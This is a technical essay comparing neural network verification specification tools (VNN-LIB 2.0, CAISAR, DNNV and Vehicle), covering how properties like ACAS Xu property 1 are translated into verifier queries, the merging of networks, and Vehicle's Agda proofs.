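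A declaration can also list several inputs and outputs. Roy and colleagues give the example of a network that takes an image and some data about it, and returns a box around an object and scores for what the object is. Users can also constrain hidden layers by referring to an intermediate result by its name in the ONNX file, but a new export that changes this name would break the query. Input and output names do not have to match those in the file, so an engineer can export a network again without rewriting properties that use only those names.

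### Declared number types

In VNN-LIB 2.0, every input and output has a declared type, such as `float32` or `real`. With `float32`, the query is about the network as it runs, with rounding at every step. With `real`, the specification's author explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, even though the result may be wrong for the deployed program. Most existing verifiers already do this, but a version 1.0 file does not record it. In version 2.0, an assessor can see from the declarations which kind of proof the author requested.

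The standard requires both sides of a comparison to have the same type, and it does not convert between types even where this would be safe. An engineer verifying an embedded network would naturally want to compare an original network that returns `float32` numbers with a quantised one that returns 8-bit integers. A floating-point query cannot compare these outputs directly, so the query's author has to use `real` for both, as in the example above, and accept the weaker guarantee.

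CAISAR is less precise on this point. Alberti and colleagues explain that its specifications use 64-bit arithmetic, whereas the ACAS Xu networks compute in 32 bits. For property 1, rounding the limit of 3.9911 to the nearest 32-bit number moves it by at most 0.00000012, or less than 0.0001 on the real score. Declaring 64-bit constants in the specification does not control the rounding inside the network.

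### Network theories and the dependence on ONNX

A VNN-LIB query refers to a network in another file, so its meaning depends on ONNX, which has no formal semantics and changes with each release. Roy and colleagues handle this with what they call a network theory, a list of everything VNN-LIB needs to know about a model format. The list includes:

- the number types that exist, and which constants belong to each ("1.1" is a valid `float64` but not a valid `int32`)
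- what counts as a model, and how to refer to the result of one of its nodes
- the mathematical function that each model computes
- the meaning of comparison and arithmetic for each number type

They define VNN-LIB in terms of this list without filling it in. If M is the set of networks and A the set of assertions, a query is satisfiable exactly when

there exists X: every assertion in A is true of X and the values that M computes from X

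A new version of ONNX requires a new network theory but no change to VNN-LIB itself. The verifier chooses the theory based on the operator-set version in the ONNX file. If a query involves several networks with different operator-set versions, the verifier should stop with an error. Real-valued queries also use a network theory, one in which `real` is the only number type and the models are functions on real numbers.

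Roy and colleagues wrote the whole standard in Agda, an interactive theorem prover, which checked that its grammar, typing rules and semantics fit together. This is a considerable improvement on version 1.0, but it leaves the hardest part undefined, which is the function that each model computes. Nobody has yet defined this formally for ONNX. The working group on a safety-related profile for ONNX began in 2024 and had announced no release date by the time of the paper. The Agda work therefore defines precisely what a query means if one already knows what the network computes, but it does not settle a disagreement between two verifiers about how an ONNX operator behaves. Verifiers would also normally read queries through a separate C++ library, which follows the same grammar and typing rules but is not the Agda code.

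### Which gaps remain

The three languages now compare as follows:

| | VNN-LIB 1.0 | VNN-LIB 2.0 | CAISAR's WhyML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several networks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Several input or output arrays | No | Yes | One vector in, one out |
| Hidden layers | No | Yes | No built-in operation |
| Number types | Undeclared | Declared, including `real` | 64-bit floats in the published examples |
| Reusable definitions | No | No | Yes |
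| Quantifiers | No | No | Yes, if CAISAR can remove them |
| Datasets | No | No | Yes |
| Negation | By hand | By hand | Automatic |
| Formal semantics | No | Yes, given a network theory | Not for the machine-learning operations |

The last row is a weakness of CAISAR that can be easy to overlook because of its richer syntax. WhyML has long been used in program verification, but Alberti and colleagues acknowledge that CAISAR's additions, such as `read_model` and `@@`, have no explicit definition in WhyML and get their meaning from the part of CAISAR that interprets them. A reader can quickly understand the property 1 specification, but would have to read CAISAR's source code to know exactly what `@@` does on an unusual network.

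Version 2.0 queries can also still be long. Assertions apply to single elements of an array and cannot refer to a whole row, so an MNIST image still needs 1,568 limits. That is reasonable for a format that programs write and read. Roy and colleagues expect tools such as CAISAR and Vehicle to provide the readable language and generate VNN-LIB from it, so I think an assessor should review the WhyML file and check the VNN-LIB with a program. For a single low-dimensional property like property 1, however, a version 2.0 query that includes the conversion would be nearly as readable as the WhyML and would not need CAISAR.

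### Which verifiers have adopted version 2.0

Verifiers can adopt VNN-LIB 2.0 in stages. The standard defines subsets of the language and a common command line through which a verifier can report which subsets it supports. A verifier that handles only one network can therefore conform to version 2.0 while rejecting queries that involve two. As a result, a user learns little from the label "supports VNN-LIB 2.0" about whether a verifier can compare an original network with its quantised version.

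Daggitt announced parsing libraries for C++, Python and Julia, and reported that they ran 2 to 1,000 times faster than the parsers in some existing verifiers. He also planned to have a team of students help developers upgrade their tools in early 2026. Roy and colleagues report that the developers of several leading verifiers, whom they do not name, have committed to supporting the standard, and that VNN-COMP 2026 would include version 2.0 benchmarks. These are commitments, so a user should check which features a verifier reports before relying on them. Roy and colleagues thank several of CAISAR's developers for suggestions. CAISAR 5.0 came out five days after the standard, and its release notes do not mention support for it.

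## How does CAISAR turn one specification into queries for several verifiers?

Most network verifiers accept an ONNX file and a list of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs, with no quantifiers, datasets or calculations before the network. None accepts WhyML, so CAISAR has to reduce every goal to this simpler form. An error in the reduction could lead a verifier to prove the wrong statement. ACAS Xu property 1, written in feet and feet per second, goes through nearly every step of the reduction.

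### From a WhyML file to a formula about numbers

Why3's parser and type checker first read the file and reject type errors, such as a comparison between a vector and a number. Property 1 is an annotated program, so Why3 then converts it into a logical goal in which the precondition implies the postcondition. Properties written directly as a `goal`, such as the MNIST one, skip this conversion. *Artifact for CAV submission 169* (2025), the replication package for Alberti and colleagues' experiments, includes Property 1 both as `P1`, which uses the network's own scale, and as `runP1'vc`, the goal that Why3 generates from the program in feet.

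The goal still contains operations that only CAISAR understands, such as `read_model`, `@@` and `mapi`, which applies a function to each element of a vector. CAISAR removes them in a step that Alberti and colleagues call interpretation. It replaces `read_model` with the network in the named file and `read_dataset` with the rows of the table, and calculates anything that involves only constants.

The quantifier needs more work. The goal begins "for all i", where i is a vector, but a verifier's variables are single numbers. The condition `has_length i 5` fixes the length, so CAISAR can replace i with five variables, x0 to x4. It then replaces `i[rho]` with x0 and applies the rescaling to each variable separately. With shortened constants, and without the allowed ranges of the inputs, the result is:

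```
for all x0, x1, x2, x3, x4:
  x0 ≥ 55947.691 and x3 ≥ 1145 and x4 ≤ 60
  ⇒ 373.95 × nn( (x0 − 19791) / 60261,
                 x1 / 6.2832,
                 x2 / 6.2832,
                 (x3 − 650) / 1100,
                 (x4 − 600) / 1200 )[0] + 7.52 ≤ 1500
```

CAISAR also turns a condition on every element of a vector into one condition per element. If the engineer omits `has_length`, CAISAR cannot determine how many variables to create. Since version 2.0, it has returned an error message requesting the missing condition, according to OCaml's release notes.

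### Adapting the formula to each verifier

Why3 then applies a series of transformations to the formula, some of which are the same for every verifier. One of these splits a conjunction into separate goals, so a statement about 100 images becomes 100 goals. Another simplifies comparisons, which turns the limit of 1500 into z ≤ 3.9911, where z is the network's first output.

Other transformations depend on the verifier. Girard-Satabin and colleagues explain in CAISAR's documentation that each tool has a driver, a file that tells Why3 which concepts the tool understands and how to interpret its output. A tool may also need a printer, a piece of code that writes the final formula in the tool's own syntax. For property 1, the printers write the condition on the output in three ways:

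```
PyRAT      y0 <= 3.9911256458...
Marabou    y0 >= 3.9911256458...
VNN-LIB    (assert (>= Y_0 3.9911256458...))
```

A query in PyRAT's own format states the property, while queries for Marabou and the VNN-LIB tools state its negation. An engineer writing these files by hand would have to remember which form each tool requires.

The negation of z ≤ 3.9911 is z > 3.9911, but CAISAR's queries use ≥ because, according to its manual, Marabou, nnenum and α,β-CROWN do not accept strict inequalities. The developers admit that this change is "not correct in general" but describe it as common practice. In a negated query, proofs remain valid because the verifier searches a slightly larger set of inputs, and if it finds nothing there, the original property holds too. A counterexample may be false, however, if its score is exactly 1500, which the property allows. Running the network on that input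 and comparing the score with the original limit would expose the error.

### Running the verifier and reading its answer

CAISAR keeps a command template for each tool. CAISAR's template for one configuration of PyRAT is:

```
%e -mp %{nnet-onnx} -pp %f --timeout %t --domain zono poly --split
```

Before the run, Why3 replaces `%e` with the path to the program, `%{nnet-onnx}` with the network file, `%f` with the property file and `%t` with the time limit. The remaining options set the shapes PyRAT uses to enclose the outputs and allow it to split the input region.

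A verifier's options can determine the verdict. The manual gives a default time limit of 20 seconds, but PyRAT took 156 seconds to prove property 6 of ACAS Xu, so an engineer who kept the default would get no answer. Users can also save alternative configurations for a tool and choose one on the command line. *Artifact for CAV submission 169* instructs users to run PyRAT with the `ACAS` configuration on the rescaled properties and with `ACASd` on the properties in feet. Although the property file does not depend on the verifier, getting good results from it often requires options chosen for that verifier. Version 5.0 added a single option that adjusts the balance between speed and precision in every supported verifier, which should reduce the need for such tuning.

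When the verifier stops, Why3 searches its output for patterns listed in the driver and converts it into a standard answer, such as "Valid", "Invalid", "Timeout" or "Unknown". According to the manual, the user can select only one verifier per command, so each verifier needs its own run.

Engineers can inspect most of these steps with CAISAR's logging options, which show the goal after interpretation, the exact text of the query and the command that started the verifier.

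### The Neural Intermediate Representation

CAISAR also needs its own description of the network, the Neural Intermediate Representation (NIR), which, like ONNX, is a graph of operations. CAISAR can convert ONNX files, files in the older NNet format and support vector machines to NIR, then export the result as an ONNX file or as logical formulas.

Each node in the graph records an operation, the nodes that supply its inputs, the shape of its result and a number type. It has exactly one result, whereas an ONNX node can have several. CAISAR's *Module Nir.Node*, the reference page for version 5.0, lists 36 kinds of node, compared with 193 operators in ONNX. These include arithmetic, matrix multiplication, common activation functions such as ReLU and Softmax, operations that rearrange arrays, and four for quantised networks. A few of the 36 have no counterpart in standard ONNX. QGemm, for example,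 is a quantised matrix multiplication from Microsoft's ONNX Runtime, and CAISAR can rewrite it as a combination of standard operators.

A NIR node that has the same name as an ONNX operator follows the operator's definition in ONNX operator set 13. The NIR therefore inherits the imprecision of the ONNX documentation.

The list also overstates what CAISAR can do with a network. The entries for Conv (convolution) and MaxPool, two standard operations in image classifiers, record no inputs, so CAISAR cannot trace a calculation through them. In the version 5.0 source code in OCaml's registry, the function that writes the NIR back to ONNX stops at both with a "not implemented yet" message. An ordinary robustness goal on a convolutional network should still work, since CAISAR can give the verifier the original ONNX file, but a goal that requires CAISAR to change the network will fail.

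### Graph editing

Property 1 in feet is such a goal. The verifier can handle conditions on the network's inputs, but here those inputs are calculated with expressions such as (x0 − 19791) / 60261. CAISAR moves these calculations into the network by writing a new ONNX file that takes the five values in feet, radians and feet per second, rescales them and passes them to the original network. The query then needs only simple limits, such as x0 ≥ 55947.691.

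The same method can merge several networks. Alberti and colleagues illustrate it with a network nn1, which has one input, and a network nn2, which has two. The goal is that, for all x0, x1 and ε within certain limits,

nn2(nn1(x1), x1 + ε) + nn1(x0) > 0

VNN-LIB 1.0 cannot express this directly, so CAISAR builds a third network, nn3, that performs the whole calculation, and the goal becomes

nn3(x0, x1, ε) > 0

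To do this, CAISAR searches the formula from the top for expressions that VNN-LIB does not support. If it can translate an expression into NIR nodes, it adds them to the new network and replaces the expression in the formula with an output of that network. Each time the formula applies an original network, CAISAR also inserts a full copy of that network into the new one.

Suppose that nn1(x) = max(0, x) and nn2(a, b) = a − b, and take x0 = 1, x1 = 2 and ε = 0.1. The original expression gives nn2(2, 2.1) + 1 = −0.1 + 1 = 0.9. The nodes of nn3 give the same result:

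| Node in nn3 | What it computes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gather(0) | x0 | 1 |
| Gather(1) | x1 | 2 |
| Gather(2) | ε | 0.1 |
| Add | x1 + ε | 2.1 |
| Copy of nn1 | nn1(x1) | 2 |
| Concat | the pair (nn1(x1), x1 + ε) | (2, 2.1) |
| Copy of nn2 | 2 − 2.1 | −0.1 |
| Another copy of nn1 | nn1(x0) | 1 |
| Add | −0.1 + 1 | 0.9 |

Gather picks one element from an array, and Concat joins values into one array. For these two networks, both forms reduce to max(0, x1) − (x1 + ε) + max(0, x0), so they agree on every input in exact arithmetic. Rounding could cause small differences if the deployed software performs the additions in a different order or at a different precision.

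The announcement of version 2.0, which introduced graph editing, says that it works "within particular patterns", and CAISAR's developers did not list them there. Alberti and colleagues are more specific. Besides alternating quantifiers and vectors of unknown length, they exclude two things:

- **Conditionals.** ONNX has an If operator, but few verifiers support it, and CAISAR does not generate it. The alternative is to split the formula into cases. If an engineer rescales an input differently above and below 10,000 feet, for example, that makes two queries, and three such independent choices can make eight.
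- **Non-linear arithmetic.** CAISAR only moves simple arithmetic that keeps the goal linear. It can multiply an input by a constant, but a product of two inputs is outside this fragment.

CAISAR also flattens the inputs, so it handles each element separately. Rescaling the five ACAS Xu inputs takes five Gather nodes, five subtractions, five divisions and a Concat, although one subtraction and one division on the whole array would give the same result. At that rate, rescaling a 784-pixel image would take 2,353 nodes. Verifiers run fastest on operations over large arrays, and Alberti and colleagues measured a substantial slowdown on the edited ACAS Xu networks. PyRAT, for instance, proved property 10 in 13 seconds on the original network but timed out on the edited one.

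### Is the merged network the right one to verify?

Roy and colleagues object to merging partly because of speed. For global robustness, the merged file for a network with 300 ReLU units has 600. Both copies receive inputs from the same domain, so the bounds on a unit in one copy also hold for its counterpart in the other. But nothing in the merged file marks them as the same unit, so the verifier will probably compute the bounds twice. They expect VNN-LIB 2.0's `equal-to` declaration, which avoids this, to make verification drastically more efficient.

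Their other objection matters more to an assessor. The product contains nn1 and nn2, but the verifier's proof is about nn3, a file that no one will deploy, so the proof applies to the product only if CAISAR built nn3 correctly. Such conversions do go wrong. The release notes for version 5.0 include a fix for a bug in the conversion from NNet to ONNX.

Nearly all current verifiers accept a single ONNX network, and most support more ONNX operators than forms of specification. Merging therefore lets tools check properties of several networks even if their developers never planned for them. VNN-LIB 2.0 could express the nn3 example with two copies of nn1, one of nn2 and equations that link them. Every variable in VNN-LIB 2.0 belongs to a network, so ε would have to become a limit on the difference between the second input of nn2 and x1. A verifier that supports only one network would reject that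 query.

Merging is also better than verifying each network separately and combining the results. In the example, let x0 lie between 0.5 and 1, x1 between 1 and 2, and ε between 0 and 0.1. The expression then equals x0 − ε, which is at least 0.4, so the goal is true. Verifying the networks separately shows that nn1(x1) lies between 1 and 2, and x1 + ε lies between 1 and 2.1. From these ranges alone, nn2 could return −1.1, and adding at least 0.5 from nn1(x0) only guarantees a total of −0.6. The proof fails because the ranges omit the fact that both numbers depend on the same x1. In nn3, a verifier that uses linear bounds can follow x1 along both paths and cancel it. The equations in a VNN-LIB 2.0 query also preserve this link, so merging has no advantage over the new standard here.

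A merged network can be closer to the product than the original ONNX file. For example, a merged ACAS Xu network that includes the rescaling covers more of what the aircraft computes.

Merging is reasonable as long as the engineer treats nn3 as a separate piece of evidence. CAISAR's `--onnx-out-dir` option saves the generated network. The artifact package also includes a script that generates an edited network, and a viewer, Netron, that a reviewer can use to compare the two graphs. Visual comparison is practical for a network as small as nn3 but not for one with thousands of nodes. For larger networks, an engineer could run the original networks and the merged one on many random inputs and check that the results match, as in the 0.9 example. This would catch a wrong constant or inputs in the wrong order, but it would not prove that the networks are equivalent.

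Graph editing also required patches to two verifiers, nnenum and Marabou, although Alberti and colleagues say that CAISAR works with existing tools without modifying them. nnenum did not allow the network's input to appear more than once in the graph, but nn3 uses its input three times. Marabou required all inputs to have the same shape. The patches, which are included in the artifact package, remove these restrictions. CAISAR's developers concede that this "somewhat contradicts" their claim, but add that the patches affect only how the tools read a network and not the theory behind them. They were also preparing to propose the changes to the developers of both verifiers. Until both projects accept them, an assessor has to know whether a verdict on an edited network came from the standard verifier or the patched one.

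### The nine supported tools

CAISAR supports four kinds of tool, and they need different inputs:

| Tool | Kind | What CAISAR sends | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | Network verifier | ONNX file, with the property in PyRAT's own format or VNN-LIB | Slow on edited networks |
| Marabou | Network verifier | ONNX or NNet file, with the negated property in Marabou's format | No strict inequalities; the main program does not support Concat, but the Python version does |
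| nnenum | Network verifier | ONNX file and VNN-LIB | No strict inequalities; needs a patch for some edited networks |
| α,β-CROWN | Network verifier | ONNX file and VNN-LIB | No strict inequalities |
| SAVer | Support vector machine analyser | The model in a text format and the data points | Robustness only |
| CVC5, Z3, Alt-Ergo | General SMT solvers | One SMT-LIB file that contains both the network and the property | CAISAR can translate only some operators |
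| AIMOS | Metamorphic tester | A network and a test to run on it | Cannot prove a property |

A verifier may appear in the table without published results for every kind of query. Alberti and colleagues report runs with PyRAT, Marabou, nnenum and SAVer, but none with α,β-CROWN, a former VNN-COMP winner, so outsiders cannot tell how well it handles CAISAR's edited networks.

SMT solvers decide whether a set of logical formulas has a solution. They have no built-in representation of neural networks, so CAISAR has to write out every weight and operation as a formula. Until version 3.0, in January 2025, this translation did not cover Gemm, the usual operator for a fully connected layer. CAISAR's configuration file lists version 1.0.2 of CVC5 as known to work, and according to an early edition of the manual, the developers had tested no other SMT solver. SMT solvers are useful mainly as a check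 on small networks, because they lack the specialised methods of network verifiers.

AIMOS is a metamorphic tester, whereas the other tools attempt a proof. It changes many inputs in a way that should have a predictable effect, such as rotating an image slightly, and compares the outputs. A failed test gives the engineer a concrete violation, but even if every test passes, the untested inputs could still contain one. A pass from AIMOS is therefore a test result, even though CAISAR's documentation lists AIMOS among the "provers".

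CAISAR also accepts gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, from the XGBoost library. It processes them separately, without the NIR.

### Support vector machines as networks

A support vector machine (SVM) compares an input with stored training examples called support vectors. With two classes, it multiplies the results by learned coefficients, adds them and a constant, and chooses a class according to the sign of the total. With more classes, it chooses between the two classes in every pair, and each choice counts as a vote. Ten digits make 45 pairs, and each digit appears in nine of them, so its score, the number of votes it receives, is between 0 and 9. The SVM chooses the digit with the highest score.

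The NIR can represent all of these operations: matrix multiplication, addition, a node that returns the sign of a number, and a final sum of the votes. Since version 4.0, CAISAR has been able to convert a complete SVM into a network and send it to any of its network verifiers, which otherwise could not read SVMs.

The ten robustness questions on which PyRAT agreed with SAVer were a test of this conversion. Alberti and colleagues used an SVM with a linear kernel (the simplest way of comparing an input with a support vector) that SAVer's developers had trained on MNIST digits. SAVer returns a three-digit code, and the test script maps each code to the verdict PyRAT should give (valid, invalid or unknown). Both tools found the classification robust at eight of the ten images and not at the other two.

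On average, PyRAT took about 450 times as long as SAVer. For 100 images, that would be 34 minutes instead of 5 seconds. The conversion is therefore a poor choice for robustness alone. It makes more sense for a property that SAVer cannot handle, such as a comparison between an SVM and the neural network meant to replace it.

The agreement is encouraging, but ten verdicts are weak evidence that the conversion is exact, because a small error in one coefficient could change the vote counts slightly without changing any of the verdicts. The test also covered only one model with a linear kernel, whereas CAISAR supports polynomial and radial basis function kernels too. The artifact package contains 100 images, so anyone could extend the comparison to the other 90 in about half an hour. A stricter test would run the original SVM and the converted network on thousands of images and compare all 45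 votes for each, which would not need a verifier.

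## How do DNNV and Vehicle differ from CAISAR?

CAISAR began rewriting network files in 2024. DNNV, which Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer built at the University of Virginia, was already doing this in 2021, mainly so that more verifiers could read the same network. Vehicle leaves the network file unchanged and solves equations to fit the property to it.

### DNNV's property language

Girard-Satabin and colleagues called DNNV the work most similar to CAISAR. The user supplies an ONNX file, a property and the name of a verifier. DNNV translates the problem, runs the verifier and reports the answer in a standard form. If the verifier returns a counterexample to the property, DNNV runs the network on it to confirm the violation.

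Users write properties in DNNP, a small language embedded in Python. A DNNP file contains imports, then definitions, then a single formula, whereas a WhyML file can contain many goals. This shortened example of local robustness for a classifier of clothing images follows one in *DNNV*, with some names changed:

```
N = Network("N")
image = (data[1][0].numpy() - mean) / std
eps = Parameter("epsilon", type=float) / std

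Forall(
    other,
    Implies(
        And(-mean / std <= other <= (1 - mean) / std,
            image - eps < other < image + eps),
        argmax(N(other)) == argmax(N(image))))
```

`argmax` returns the position of the highest score. The user sets ε on the command line as a fraction of the range from black to white, and the file converts it to the network's scale. With a `std` of 0.353, an ε of 0.1 becomes about 0.283. The formula compares each label with the network's own label for the original image, whereas CAISAR's MNIST tutorial uses the correct label from the dataset.

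Because DNNP is Python, an engineer can import the code that prepared the training data instead of rewriting it. The property then depends on every package the file imports. The published example downloads its images from the internet when it runs, so an assessor who has only the property file does not have the data it refers to.

DNNP has a quantifier, `Forall`, although Cordeiro and colleagues describe it as lacking quantifiers. They also say it lacks strong typing, which is fair because Python does not check array sizes in advance.

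### Rewriting networks and properties

DNNV applies seven kinds of simplification to a network. The most useful one removes batch normalisation, an operation that rescales the results of a layer and that Marabou and Neurify, another verifier, did not support. Once training has ended, batch normalisation only multiplies by a constant and adds another, so DNNV can merge it into the layer before it. For example, if a layer computes y = 2x + 1 and batch normalisation computes z = 3y − 4, one layer can compute both:

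z = 3(2x + 1) − 4 = 6x − 1

The two versions agree in exact arithmetic but may round differently. Other simplifications delete operators that do nothing, combine consecutive layers, or merge explicit padding into the convolution that follows. As a result, DNNV could read 31 ONNX operators in 2021, compared with 15 for nnenum and 12 for Marabou.

DNNV also rewrites properties, because some verifiers accept only one kind. It starts from the usual form, P(x) ⇒ Q(N(x)), and works as follows:

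1. It negates the property and writes the result as a list of alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative becomes a separate problem.
2. For each problem, it adds a layer after the network with one ReLU unit per output condition. A unit returns 0 if its condition holds and a positive number if it does not.
3. It adds a second layer with two outputs: the sum of those units, and the constant 0.
4. It asks the verifier to prove that the first output always exceeds the second. This looks like an ordinary robustness property, in which the first of two classes must always win.

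For the toy network f from earlier and the property f(x) ≤ 1.5, the negated condition is f(x) > 1.5, and the first output is roughly max(0, 1.5 − f(x)). Since f(1) = 1, the first output at x = 1 is 0.5, which exceeds 0 as required. If some input made f(x) equal 2, the first output would be 0 and the verifier would report a violation.

The property allows a score of exactly 1.5, but the two outputs would then tie. To handle this case, DNNV moves the limit up to the next number that the computer can represent. CAISAR instead replaces > with ≥, so a counterexample on the limit may be false. DNNV's correction is exact for floating-point numbers, but a verifier that reasons about real numbers could miss a violation between the old limit and the new one.

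The reduction lets tools with very limited input formats handle new properties. One of the developers' example properties requires that if the network classifies an image as a coat, the score for "pullover" is at least the score for "sneaker". MIPVerify, which only handles robustness, could not take this property directly, and a Neurify user would have had to write code and recompile the verifier. The drawback, as with CAISAR's merged networks, is that the verifier's proof is about an edited file.

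### How many more benchmarks each verifier could run

DNNV's developers tested it with 13 verifiers and the 19 benchmarks that earlier work had used to evaluate them. For each of the 247 pairs, they checked whether the verifier could run the benchmark as published and whether it could run it through DNNV. They excluded 24 pairs because eight verifiers could not handle the activation functions in three benchmarks.

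| | Without DNNV | Through DNNV |
|---|---|---|
| All 223 feasible pairs | 68 (30%) | 166 (74%) |
| Planet, out of 19 benchmarks | 5 | 16 |
| nnenum, out of 19 benchmarks | 1 | 13 |

The developers counted a pair as supported if the verifier could run, whether or not it reached a verdict. The study therefore measures how much translation work DNNV saves, but not how many more properties users can prove. Using DNNV could also reduce support. Three verifiers could read a collision-detection benchmark in its original format, but DNNV could not, because the benchmark's network used a form of max pooling that ONNX could not express.

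It is uncertain whether anyone still maintains DNNV. Its published list of 13 verifiers dates from 2021 and includes neither PyRAT nor α,β-CROWN. About 2,000 of DNNV's 8,400 lines of code connect it to particular verifiers, and someone has to update that code when a verifier's interface changes. Prospective users can check the repository for recent activity before choosing DNNV.

### Array sizes in Vehicle's types

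Vehicle is a functional language, so a specification consists of small functions that build on one another. This fragment follows an example by Cordeiro and colleagues, with minor changes:

```
type Image = Tensor Real [28, 28]
type Label = Index 10

@network
classify : Image -> Tensor Real [10]

advises : Image -> Label -> Bool
advises x i =
  forall j . j != i => classify x ! i > classify x ! j
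```

`Tensor Real [28, 28]` is a 28-by-28 array of real numbers, `Index 10` is a whole number from 0 to 9, and `!` picks one element from an array. If an engineer applies `classify` to a 32-by-32 image, the type checker rejects the file before any verifier starts. Types that contain values are called dependent types. CAISAR's users have to state an array's length as a separate condition, and if they omit it, they find out only when CAISAR tries to translate the goal.

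Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of both CAISAR and Vehicle, consider CAISAR's lack of dependent types a weakness. They also note that Vehicle connects to far fewer tools than CAISAR and cannot make several solvers work together.

### Solving for the engineer's variables

VNN-LIB has variables only for a network's inputs and outputs, but engineers often want to write about other quantities, such as a distance in feet. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, describe how Vehicle handles this. In one of their examples, the user asks whether there are positive numbers a0 and a1 for which

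f(a0 + a1, a0 − a1) > 0

CAISAR would build a new network that performs the addition and subtraction before calling f. Vehicle calls the two inputs of f x0 and x1, and solves for a0 and a1:

a0 = (x0 + x1) / 2 and a1 = (x0 − x1) / 2

The query then requires both of these expressions and the output of f to be positive. If the verifier returns x0 = 3 and x1 = 1, Vehicle can report a0 = 2 and a1 = 1, the values the engineer asked about. The verifier works on the original network file. For ACAS Xu, the same method converts limits in feet into limits on the rescaled inputs, which engineers used to calculate by hand.

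Solving equations for each array element separately would be slow, because the number of steps in the usual method grows with the cube of the number of variables, reaching about 480 million for a 784-pixel image. Vehicle therefore tries to solve for a whole array at once, and works on rows or single elements only if that fails. In tests by Daggitt and colleagues, it compiled all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in 0.47 seconds. For robustness and monotonicity properties, compilation time grew in proportion to the input size, from 100 to 6,000 elements. When they disabled the whole-array step, compiling robustness properties soon became impractical. These times do not include verification.

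Vehicle also removes unnecessary copies of a network. If a specification requires f(a) > 0 and f(a) < 1, Vehicle's first translation contains two copies of f, and a later step keeps only one because their inputs are equal. CAISAR inserts a full copy each time a formula applies a network. Vehicle also accepts "if" expressions and splits them into cases automatically, whereas CAISAR does not support them.

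However, Vehicle cannot always solve the equations. If the property applies a one-input network to a0 + a1, with no other equation for either variable, Vehicle has one equation for two unknowns, and its published algorithm stops with an error. CAISAR's method would work here, since its new network can take a0 and a1 as inputs and add them.

### From queries back to the property

A property can produce several queries, and the same answer can mean different things for each one. Suppose an engineer wants to know that the output of f is always at least 0.5 and that it reaches 0.75 for some input. Vehicle generates two queries:

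- Is there an x with f(x) < 0.5? The answer must be "no".
- Is there an x with f(x) ≥ 0.75? The answer must be "yes".

Someone who read "satisfiable" as a failure in both cases would reject a network that meets the second requirement. Vehicle stores the correct interpretation in a `.vcl-plan` file and uses it to determine whether the original property holds. It keeps this file in a folder called the verification cache, along with the queries, the results, any counterexamples, and hashes (short fingerprints) of the specification, networks and datasets. The `validate` command recalculates the hashes of the networks and datasets and reports an error if they have changed. It also fails if someone has only moved or renamed a file.

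Despite its general design, Vehicle can currently call only one verifier, Marabou, according to *Verifying a specification*, a page in the manual for version 0.26.1. Vehicle can also export VNN-LIB files, which an engineer can run through α,β-CROWN, but the engineer would then have to apply the plan to the answers by hand. According to the manual, Vehicle does not check whether a verifier supports the network's layers. Unlike DNNV, it also does not simplify networks.

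### Linking a network to a proof about a car

Vehicle's main advantage over DNNV and CAISAR is that it can pass a verified property to Agda. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke et al., 2022) demonstrates this on a simulated car that must stay on a straight road in a crosswind. The road extends 3 units on either side of the car's starting position. At each step, the wind speed changes by at most 1, and a sensor reports the car's position with an error of at most 0.25. The network takes the new reading s′ and the previous reading s, and returns a change c in the car's sideways velocity.

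The proof in Agda needs only one fact about the network:

|s′| ≤ 3.25 and |s| ≤ 3.25 ⇒ |c + 2s′ − s| < 1.25

Let d be the car's next position if the wind does not change, which is its position plus its velocity plus the wind speed. After the network has acted, most terms cancel, leaving

d = r − 2e′ + e

where r is c + 2s′ − s, and e′ and e are the errors in the new and previous readings. It follows that |d| is less than 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2. A change in the wind adds at most 1, so the car stays less than 3 units from the centre. The next reading is then within 3.25, so the network's precondition holds again, and the argument repeats for every later step.

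Vehicle turns the fact into two Marabou queries, one for each side of the absolute value, and writes an Agda file that states the result. When Agda checks this file, it calls Vehicle, which looks up the result in the cache so that Marabou does not have to run again. Agda checks the reasoning about the car but not the fact about the network, which depends on Marabou and Vehicle being correct. The Agda model also uses exact fractions, whereas a deployed controller would round.

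The network had more than 20,000 nodes, while earlier proofs of this kind in Coq, another interactive theorem prover, used networks of 10 or 20 nodes. Daggitt and colleagues concede that the task was easy and the network far larger than necessary. The result shows that the link works for a large network, but not that engineers can find such a convenient property for a realistic vehicle. Neither DNNV nor CAISAR has a comparable published whole-system proof.

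### Training a network on the same property

A network trained only on data will often fail its specification, so engineers may want to include the property in training. Vehicle can compile a specification into a loss function, the number that training tries to reduce. One simple translation turns f(x) ≤ 1.5 into

loss = max(0, f(x) − 1.5)

The loss is zero when the property holds for x and grows with the size of the violation. According to the release notes for Vehicle 0.9.0, Python users create such functions with `load_loss_function`. Training reduces the loss only on the inputs it uses, so the engineer still has to verify the trained network.

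Cordeiro and colleagues report that, in earlier work, the property used in training differed from the one the verifier checked, even for simple robustness. Using one specification for both training and verification prevents this mismatch.

### Does the criticism of CAISAR still hold?

Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey first posted their paper on Vehicle's compiler in February 2024 and have since revised it. The current version, which cites the December 2025 release of VNN-LIB 2.0, still makes three criticisms of DNNV and CAISAR: that a specification can apply only one network, and only once; that quantifiers are restricted; and that users cannot in general include calculations before the network, such as rescaling.

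The first criticism no longer applies to CAISAR, because version 2.0, released in June 2024, can translate properties of several networks. Daggitt himself co-wrote the 2025 paper by Cordeiro and colleagues, which credits CAISAR with this ability. A footnote in the compiler paper raises the same two objections to merged files as Roy and colleagues, and both still apply to CAISAR. The first criticism still applies to DNNV as published, because its property reduction starts from a single network and a single input.

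The criticism of CAISAR's quantifiers is only partly right. CAISAR accepts "for all" and "there exists", including over the elements of a vector, and Vehicle also rejects formulas that alternate them. Vehicle's advantages here are its "if" expressions and array types. CAISAR's version of property 1 in feet already includes rescaling, but CAISAR adds separate nodes for every input element to do this, which Vehicle avoids.

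Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey also say that the compilation algorithms of the two older tools, DNNV and CAISAR, are unpublished. However, DNNV's developers published their property reduction, with a proof that it preserves the property's meaning, and Alberti and colleagues have since described CAISAR's graph editing.

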